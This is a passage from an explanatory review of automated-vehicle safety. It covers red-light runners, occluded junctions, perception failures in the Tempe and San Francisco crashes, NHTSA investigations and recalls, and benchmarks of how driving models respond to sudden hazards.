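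A larger share of alarms may also be false in real traffic than in tests. *Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Collision Detection Using Trajectory Prediction and Geometric Intersection Analysis* reports a roadside system that predicted movements two seconds ahead in 50 simulated accident scenarios. It detected 89 per cent of the collisions, and 30 per cent of its alarms were false. That 30 per cent would probably be much higher in ordinary traffic, where collisions are far rarer. Models may also not work well in places where they weren't trained. Jahan (2026) trained models of crossing risk in one location and tested them in another, where the best scored 0.647 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

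### Waiting, slowing and stopping

If the automated car is stopped at the line when its light turns green, it can wait for the red-light runner to pass. Aurora, a US company that develops automated trucks, reports in *Anticipating and avoiding a collision with a red light runner* that its system detected a pickup approaching at speed as the light changed and delayed its start. The pickup went through the junction four seconds after the change. A vehicle that had pulled away at once, at a moderate 1.5 m/s², would have travelled 12 m by then, far enough at many junctions to be in the pickup's path.

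Aurora does not give the pickup's speed. If it was traveling at 45 mph, it would have been 80 m away when the light changed, and its driver could still have stopped with ordinary braking. There would have been only weak evidence at that moment that the pickup would run the light, but staying still for another second or two delays a waiting vehicle very little.

Waiting a fixed time after every green would avoid many violators without any prediction, but it would also hold up traffic at every junction. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) describes Waymo's cars as now "flooring it the second the light goes green". A car that usually starts promptly can still wait when its sensors detect a reason to. In an example from Waymo (2017), a car stayed at the line on green because an ambulance was approaching from the right.

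An automated car can slow down before it decides whether to stop, and so have more time to watch the other driver. In Aurora's *Avoiding a collision at an intersection*, the automated vehicle has a green light, detects a red-light runner and slows down, which leaves it enough time to stop fully. Slowing from 35 to 25 mph shortens the stopping distance from 20 to 11 m, with the same response time and braking as before.

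Aurora chose these examples for publication, so they don't show how often its system misses a violator or waits for a driver who then stops.

### Traffic behind a blocked corner

When a building or truck hides the side road, the planner can assume a vehicle may be just out of view and compute every place it could reach in the next few seconds. Researchers call this set-based prediction, and *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) cites a version that accounts for both occlusion and traffic rules.

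Suppose the automated car is travelling at 35 mph and has reached the last point from which it can stop, 20 m before the side road's traffic lane. If it continues, it needs about 1.7 seconds to clear that lane. A hidden car at 45 mph would cover 34 m in that time, so the automated car needs a clear view at least that far up the side road. If the corner of a building stands 15 m to the side of the automated car's path and 6 m short of the side road's lane, sensors at the front of the car have a view of only 21 m up the side road.

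At 22 mph (35 km/h), the last point where the car can stop is only 9 m from the lane. From there it can see 45 m up the side road. It still needs to see 31 m, because it takes almost as long to clear the lane. Slowing down helps in this case mainly because the car gets closer to the corner before it has to decide whether to stop.

Whether the car should slow at a blocked corner on a green light depends on what the planner assumes about hidden drivers. If it assumes they obey the signal, the car won't slow and has no protection against a red-light runner, but if it assumes any of them might run the light, the car has to slow at every blocked corner. The action threshold offers a compromise because the car slows only when the chance that a hidden vehicle exists, runs the light and arrives at the wrong moment is high enough. That chance is usually tiny, but it rises when, for example, the automated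 car is among the first to move after the lights change.

Another vehicle can also block the car's view. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) simulated a reported Waymo crash in which traffic in the next lane had hidden a red-light runner. Data from roadside sensors revealed the hidden vehicle. The automated car stood at the stop line throughout, so the simulation showed that the data could extend its view, but it did not test whether the car could use the data in time to avoid a crash.

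### Messages from vehicles and traffic lights

A traffic light can broadcast its current state along with a map of the junction. An approaching vehicle compares these with its own speed and position, and warns its driver if it is about to cross on red. An automated car can use the same broadcast to get the signal that cross traffic faces instead of inferring it. A forecast of when the light will next change would be even more useful, but Milligan notes that the message standard makes this field optional and that it stays blank in practice.

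Most of these systems warn the driver who might run the light. In *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations*, He, Zamanpour and colleagues (2024) built a display for Minnesota drivers that shows how hard to brake, updated every second. In simulation, it reduced the car's peak deceleration by up to 72.2 per cent compared with driving without it. Arafat, Sadeghvaziri and Javid (2025) simulated a red-light warning system with coordinated signals and found 75 per cent fewer violations.

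Projections of deaths and crashes prevented are much less certain. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation and Real-World Testing of a Red Light Running Warning System* (2025) estimates that the Minnesota system could prevent about 7,700 crashes a year at 640 junctions with 10 per cent of vehicles connected. This total includes assumed reductions in crashes from speeding, distraction and improper turns. Milligan estimates that in-car warnings could prevent 855 deaths a year in the US. He assumes that 87 per cent of severe cases involve drivers whom a warning could help, a figure based on six severe crashes.

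The traffic light can also protect other road users by holding every direction on red while a violator passes. Komol et al. describe a radar system that tracks vehicles up to 150 m from the stop line and might prevent a third of red-light-running crashes. He et al. cite an earlier system that detected every violation but had a false-alarm rate of up to 30 per cent. A false alarm only makes people wait a little longer at a red light, which does less harm than hard braking in moving traffic. But extending the red no longer works once the cross traffic has a green light, and it would not have helped in Mountain View.

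The messages also contain errors. In the Ipswich pilot, most false alarms came from inaccurate positions or from a delay between the light changing and the vehicle receiving the update. At 45 mph, a vehicle travels 10 m during a half-second delay. Other false alarms came from lanes shared by turning and straight-on traffic, where the system could not tell whether a driver would take a legal turn on a green arrow or continue through a red light. If a violator's vehicle has no transmitter and no roadside sensor detects it, the automated car can rely only on its own sensors.

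## How does perception fail?

When an automated car relies only on its own sensors, a mistake in its list of road users can cause a crash even if prediction and planning work as designed.

### Kinds of failure

- Missed object: detection software gives each possible object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, so a dark, distant or oddly shaped road user may never reach the list. Lowering the threshold lets in more real objects but also more phantoms, which are objects that don't exist.
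- Late detection: the object reaches the list with too little room left to stop or steer clear.
- Wrong class: the software expects different movements from different kinds of road user. A vehicle will probably follow its lane, while a pedestrian may walk across it.
- Lost history: if the software fails to link an object's position to its earlier ones, the object looks new and the software can't tell which way it is moving.
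- Wrong place or time: the car may misjudge its own position on the map or another road user's position relative to itself. Old data has the same effect, because the road user has since moved.
- Occlusion: besides buildings and other vehicles, the car's own body can hide a person lying close to it.
- Misread signal: the software gets the colour of a traffic light wrong, or overlooks a stop sign or a police officer's gesture.
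- Unnoticed loss of view: glare, fog or dust weakens a sensor, and the software goes on treating its output as complete.

One perception failure often causes another. In the first death of a pedestrian hit by an automated test car, the car repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian, which kept erasing its record of how the pedestrian had moved.

### Tempe, March 2018

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a crash in Tempe, Arizona, from the car's own data. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS). At 9.58pm on 18 March 2018, it was driving north at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across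 the road from the left, at a place with no crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting.

The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and reported no sensor faults on the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 m away, more than three times the distance it needed to stop. NTSB's timeline shows what the software did with that time:

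| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
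| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
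| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The safety driver turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | The safety driver brakes |

Uber's software assigned a goal to most classes of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the class changed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves almost 6 m sideways between 5.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact. The software recorded positions during that time but never combined them into a path across the road.

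In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a marked crossing. The car's automated driving system could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

The software slowed the car slightly before the crash, but only because a right turn was coming up. In emergencies, Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay applied if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The safety driver was supposed to take over in that second, but received no alert when it began. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false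 alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake at its limit only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices affected the crash. At 2.6 seconds the car was about 50 m from the point of impact. It needed about 48 m to stop within Uber's braking limits, including a 0.3-second delay, so a correct prediction then would have been just early enough. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 m away and could no longer stop within those limits. Braking at 7 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, without the slow build-up, would still have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 27 mph (43 km/h). Tempe police calculated that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have reduced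 the impact speed to about 20 mph (32 km/h). According to IIHS figures, few pedestrians hit at that speed die.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 simulations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

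The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before it. The car travelled only about 35 cm between when she turned the wheel and the impact, so her steering can't have made much difference. But it meant that a person was nominally in control when the car hit the woman, and other late takeovers create the same problem.

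NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor oversight of its drivers. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as the system allows even when it cannot prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber's estimate is plausible because the sensors had detected her well before then.

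### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the robotaxi, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from their published findings and notes that the public version of Exponent's report is redacted.

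The Cruise robotaxi's perception worked well up to the first collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman and the car that hit her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her, and that Exponent concluded the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

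The more serious perception failures came after the robotaxi hit her. She fell, and most of her body, apart from her legs, was outside the lidar's view. The left wheel ran over her before the robotaxi stopped. The software then treated the frontal impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to pull over to the kerb after such a collision. The robotaxi moved forward about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her underneath.

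Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to identify that the robotaxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Here the manoeuvre depended on three errors: the robotaxi misidentified the type of impact, misidentified the lane and lost track of the woman. Correcting any one of them might have kept the robotaxi where it was. A person who disappears directly in front of the bumper is probably still there. Tracking software can account for this by keeping an object on its list after the sensors lose it, and treating its last known position as occupied until the sensors detect that the space is clear.

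Cruise paid for both investigations, but Exponent's main findings were damaging to the company, which makes them more credible. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman reports that many Cruise leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

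### The Dallas red light

In May 2026, a driver's dashcam in Dallas recorded a Waymo running a red light on Irving Boulevard. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection* quotes the driver, who said the car kept edging forward as if to turn and then drove into traffic. The Waymo initiated the conflict, and the human drivers responded by avoiding it. Nobody reported an injury.

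Waymo told FOX 4 that the light was "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the right-turn lane, and that it was working on the problem. Software has to find a traffic light in the camera image, work out which lanes it controls and identify the lit colour. A lamp that is faint, or that faces away from the camera, is harder to detect, and its colour is harder to identify. Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't specify whether the software read the light as green, classified it as switched off or failed to detect it.

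It also explains only part of what happened. Cross traffic was moving through the junction, which was strong evidence that the Waymo's light was red. Yan's team used the same kind of inference to fill in missing signals in Waymo's recordings. A car that can't read its light can wait until other evidence makes the signal clear, so the planning software probably also contributed to the error.

According to FOX 4, police in Austin, Texas, reported that some robotaxis had failed to follow officers' hand signals, and the city's school district released videos of Waymos passing school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. These reports don't show whether the software missed the signals or detected them and responded wrongly. NHTSA confirmed that it was analysing 16 crashes involving automated vehicles in Dallas and Austin.

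### Cameras that lose their view

If fog hides a stopped car, detection software may report an empty road, just as it would if no car were there. The system therefore needs a separate check, often called degradation detection, of how well its sensors are working.

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's version of this check works. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 assistance that relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and six more that may be related, which the agency will analyse.

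In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the check on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA raised concerns about both the original and the updated version. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is not a reliable crash rate.

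The car has to alert the driver when visibility drops, because an alert triggered by detecting an obstacle can easily come too late. Suppose fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 30 m away. At 35 mph, the software still has room to stop. But if it fails to brake and only alerts the driver, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond cannot stop in time.

If a system alerts drivers early, at every patch of low sun, they may learn to ignore it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how often the check detects poor visibility correctly, how often it raises false alarms, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the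 effect on drivers' ability to respond.

In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether better image processing can solve the problem. In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA asked for test results, a list of the vehicles that have the feature and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asked for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Radar is largely unaffected by glare, so it might have detected some of the vehicles that the cameras missed, but the crash summaries don't show whether it would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

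Tesla had until 12 August to reply. An October timeline by Digital Trends (2026) lists no recall or closure of the investigation. An engineering analysis is a stage of an investigation and does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Developers usually compare detection software by its average accuracy on recorded drives in which people have marked the real objects. Kaul and colleagues point out that this measure treats all errors equally, so missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane counts the same as missing a vehicle 10 m directly ahead.

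Kaul and colleagues instead score each error by the braking or steering it would demand. If the automated car is closing on an object at speed *u*, from a distance *R* and with a response time *t*, and the object's own speed is constant, then:

braking needed = *u*²/2(*R* − *u* × *t*)

A missed object's score is the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it at any moment while the software was missing it. At a closing speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h) and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car needs to brake at 4.2 m/s² for a vehicle 10 m ahead, but at only 0.7 m/s² for one 50 m ahead, even in its own lane. A separate steering score gives the sideways acceleration needed to get past the object.

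Kaul's team scored phantoms differently because the danger is needless braking. They multiplied the average braking demand by the time the phantom lasted. A 12-second phantom with an average demand of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while a 1.5-second phantom with an average demand of 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. The worst phantom in the study scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is far faster than any of these cars was travelling. The score can therefore rank phantoms, but it doesn't measure how much a real car would slow down.

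Of the three detection systems that Kaul's team tested, AB3DMOT and CenterPoint used lidar alone, while BEVFusion combined lidar and cameras. These are the results for cars in nuScenes, one of the two collections of recorded drives:

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total phantom score (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
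| Missed cars demanding at least 4 m/s² | 696 | 764 | 919 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but they required a third less braking in total because the average phantom required less. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars overall and the most cars that required hard braking, so developers most worried about missed vehicles might not choose it. The comparison depends partly on settings, because all three systems used the same confidence threshold but calculate confidence differently. In the other collection, AB3DMOT had fewer phantoms and a lower total score than CenterPoint.

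Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors across both collections, counting both misses and phantoms, fell below the thresholds that Kaul's team set for critical errors. Even a long error can be mild. BEVFusion missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the braking demand peaked at 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

Time to collision (TTC) doesn't reliably identify serious misses either. Of 3,237 missed objects that required deceleration of more than 3 m/s², 32 per cent had a TTC above 4 seconds. The usual TTC calculation assumes constant speeds, so it doesn't account for a vehicle ahead that is braking.

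The effort scores flag many harmless errors. To decide which objects could collide with the car, Kaul's team considered every position each object could reach within certain limits on acceleration, but ignored lanes and kerbs. As a result, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that scored as critical in nuScenes were not in the automated car's path, and most of these were more than 20 m to the side. A stricter test, which followed a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced critical misses across the three systems from 2,946 to 47, but it could also discard real dangers, such as a vehicle that later swerves into the car's path.

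The scores require recordings in which people have marked the real objects, so a moving car can't calculate them. They also depend on how testers match detections to objects. Kaul's team counted an object as missed if the software placed it more than 2 m from its true position, although a planner might cope well with an error of 2.1 m. The recordings can't show how a planner would have responded to these errors, so the team recommends the scores for finding cases worth closer study, not for certifying that a car is safe.

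## What goes wrong when the car sees the other road user and still responds badly?

An automated car can detect a road user in good time and still crash because its software predicts the wrong path for that road user, chooses a poor manoeuvre, or responds in a way that the driver behind does not expect. Such faults can also make earlier perception errors worse, as they did in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in October 2023.

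Much of the evidence comes from recall filings. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect and the remedy to NHTSA. For an automated car, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files. The filings include causes that press reports lack, but they are the companies' own accounts and contain little data that outsiders can check.

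### Predicting the wrong path

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's Lexus cars in Mountain View went round some sandbags in a wide lane. As it moved back towards the centre, it hit the side of a bus. According to Google's report to California regulators, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash*, both the car and the test driver, who was there to catch the software's mistakes, "believed the bus would slow" or let the car continue. The impact came three seconds later. A car can stop from 35 mph in less than three seconds, so the Google car could probably have waited once the bus failed to slow.

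On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco crashed while turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was doing about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a right-turn and bus lane with a 25 mph limit. The robotaxi's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. But the other car left the lane, went straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear. *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people, which the recall report does not mention.

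The other car's speed made a right turn doubtful, even though it was in a lane where one was likely. Rounding a corner with a 10 m radius at 40 mph would take about 32 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than three times what tyres can normally provide. The driver would first have had to slow to roughly 15 mph, which takes about 17 m of hard braking. A car still doing 40 mph within 17 m of the corner was therefore almost certainly going straight on. The filing doesn't say how far the car was from the corner when the robotaxi braked, so the software may have had to act before the car's speed showed that it wouldn't turn.

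Cruise wrote that the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. Police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns, updated the prediction software on 6 July, and then gradually allowed the turns again. It concluded that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise added in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), which it attached to its filing, that NHTSA had suggested using a recall notice to inform the public.

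Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. But one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. With a 95% confidence interval, the true rate could be as high as one in 22,000 turns, and a large fleet would make that many turns quickly.

Three years later, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported a similar fault. On 8 April 2025, one of its robotaxis, which was empty, collided with a car in Las Vegas, causing no injuries. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan a path on that basis. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi could not respond in time.

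A driver edging out of a driveway often hasn't decided whether to go. If the software estimates a 95 per cent chance that the driver will pull out, a manoeuvre that is safe only if that happens will fail one time in twenty. As with a possible red-light runner, the planner can slow the car and commit to a path once the driver's movement is clearer.

Zoox found in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. At that speed, a car needs about 25 m to stop and travels another 9 m for every half second it delays braking. At 25 mph, it needs about 11 m to stop and travels less than 6 m in half a second, so a wrong prediction is easier to correct. Zoox paused its driverless cars, resumed service on slower roads after two days, and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

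### When one goal overrides another

The planner has to rank its goals as well as predict other people's movements. A robotaxi should stay still for a school bus with flashing red lights, but it should also get out of the way of a bus it is blocking. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how its software ranked these two goals in the wrong order. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the software had calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

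The software already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, but the rule did not cause this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions triggered the rule in situations where it should not have applied. A test of the prediction software alone could easily have missed this.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It finished updating 3,067 cars on 17 November 2025 so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the school bus. However, NTSB is investigating school-bus incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations came after Waymo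 said it had installed the update.

That count does not show whether violations became more or less frequent, because Waymo used the old release on the road for only about three months and has driven for a year since. Some later violations may also have another cause, such as failing to detect the stop arm. Still, if the remedy had been complete, there would have been few later violations.

Waymo has also recalled its cars over how they rank hazards on freeways. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The Straits Times reports that Waymo updated the software in June, but by November it had filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and stopped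 using freeways while it worked on a fix.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a case in which a car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing is often a sensible compromise when a detection is uncertain, but here only stopping would have been safe.

Another recall from November 2026 concerns police officers directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, relaying the filing, describes a crash on 8 May in which an officer waved a Waymo to a stop. It did stop, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a motoring site with a mocking tone, but The Straits Times gives the same outline from Reuters. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of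 the original, probably covers the same crash. It gives the location as Austin and records a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries. The car obeyed the officer's signal at first, but its software should have kept it stopped until the officer waved it on, whether or not the officer was in view.

### Why planners favour braking in lane

Braking in lane is simpler for the software than swerving. The car already monitors the road directly ahead most closely, and drivers behind are supposed to leave room for it to slow. Before swerving, the planner must also establish that the space beside the car will stay free, accounting for any cyclist coming up from behind, and predict which way the original hazard will move.

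A swerve is also harder to cancel than braking. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and the hazard proves false, it has lost about 5 mph and can carry on. If it instead swerves at 5 m/s² for half a second before the software corrects itself, it has moved 0.6 m sideways and is still moving sideways at 2.5 m/s. Stopping that motion takes another half second and another 0.6 m, so the car ends up more than 1.2 m from its original line. In an ordinary lane, that puts part of the car over the marking.

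These differences matter most when the software is unsure. Suppose a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) detects what may be a pedestrian 27 m ahead. It needs about 25 m to steer clear but 31 m to stop, so braking would leave an impact at about 19 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, a pedestrian hit at that speed has roughly a 16 per cent chance of serious or fatal injury, and one hit at 45 mph has about a 90 per cent chance. Let *p* be the probability that the pedestrian is real and *e* the probability that the swerve hits another pedestrian at full speed. The risk is *p* × 0.16 for braking and *e* × 0.90 for swerving, so swerving is better only if:

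*e* < 0.18 × *p*

If the first pedestrian is certainly there, swerving is the better choice even with a 17 per cent chance of hitting someone else. If there is only a one in ten chance that the pedestrian is real, the chance of hitting someone else must be below 2 per cent for swerving to be better. The example leaves out skidding and rear-end collisions. It also shows that a planner that always brakes in lane will hit some pedestrians it could have steered round.

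An automated car can itself create a conflict when an ordinary planning error takes it out of its lane. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 62 occasions between August and December 2025 when the company's vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, in some cases stopping in front of oncoming traffic. The causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. None of these incidents was an emergency swerve, and none led to a crash. Zoox corrected some of the causes in November and others in December.

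### Responses that other drivers do not expect

Whether braking in lane is safe still depends on the driver behind. A driver following at 30 mph (48 km/h) might take 1.5 seconds to respond and then brake at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², that driver needs a gap of about 7 m to avoid hitting it. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs about 24 m, which is more than many people leave in city traffic. An emergency stop can therefore cause a crash from behind even when the road ahead is clear.

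In April 2024, motorcycles rear-ended two Zoox test cars within four days. Both cars were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. In a chronology for NHTSA, Zoox wrote that the first motorcyclist, in Las Vegas, was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the car. The second, in San Francisco, was riding between lanes of traffic, came up quickly behind the car and moved from one side of the car's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

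Zoox changed the software and reported no further cases. It told NHTSA that in its preliminary view neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was low. It still filed a recall in March 2025, partly because of the agency's position. The recall covered 258 vehicles (The Robot Report, *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles*, 2025).

A crash in Denver on 27 August 2026 is harder to judge, because the people involved disagree about whether the automated car had a reason to stop. According to CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*, an empty Waymo stopped on West 8th Avenue as it approached Delaware Street. Mark Kibler stopped his van behind it, and Alfredo Arrieta's car then hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both men had minor injuries.

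Kibler said the Waymo "just stopped" in the road, with no traffic ahead and nobody crossing. Arrieta also said he could see no reason for the stop. The place where the drivers said the car stopped had no stop sign, signal or marked crossing. Waymo said its car had slowed steadily and stopped for a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb to cut across the street, and who then crossed safely.

Kibler's account and Waymo's may both be accurate. A person standing at the kerb is not yet crossing, and a van driver watching the car ahead could easily miss them. Video from the Waymo would show whether the pedestrian was there, but not whether stopping was wise, which depends on how likely the pedestrian was to step out and how much traffic was behind.

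Harsh braking does not seem to have caused the crash, because Kibler had time to stop, sound his horn and watch other cars go round before Arrieta arrived. Arrieta told CBS Colorado that he looked up and his airbags were going off, which suggests that he wasn't watching the road just before the impact. Police cited him for following too closely, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). The citation settles who broke a traffic rule, but a human driver might have waved the pedestrian across, or driven on, and spent less time stopped in a lane of moving traffic.

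### Learned models and sudden hazards

Some newer single-network driving systems turn camera images directly into a planned path. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six such models respond when a hazard suddenly blocks the way. Four of them (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) are vision-language-action models, built from networks trained on images and text. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, built from networks that generate video.

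The team took 4,273 scenes from real drives at 5 to 40 km/h and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. It put each object where the front bumper of the recorded car would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes came from the object. An ordinary image detector found the objects in 99.3 per cent of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to detect.

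The main score is the increase in the share of safe plans when the model has the edited images instead of the originals. A plan is safe if it avoids a collision for which the car would be at fault and, where map data exists, stays on the drivable road. A score of zero means that the model did no better than if the object had been invisible. With two seconds' warning, the increases in percentage points were:

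| Model and source of scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, Nvidia | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
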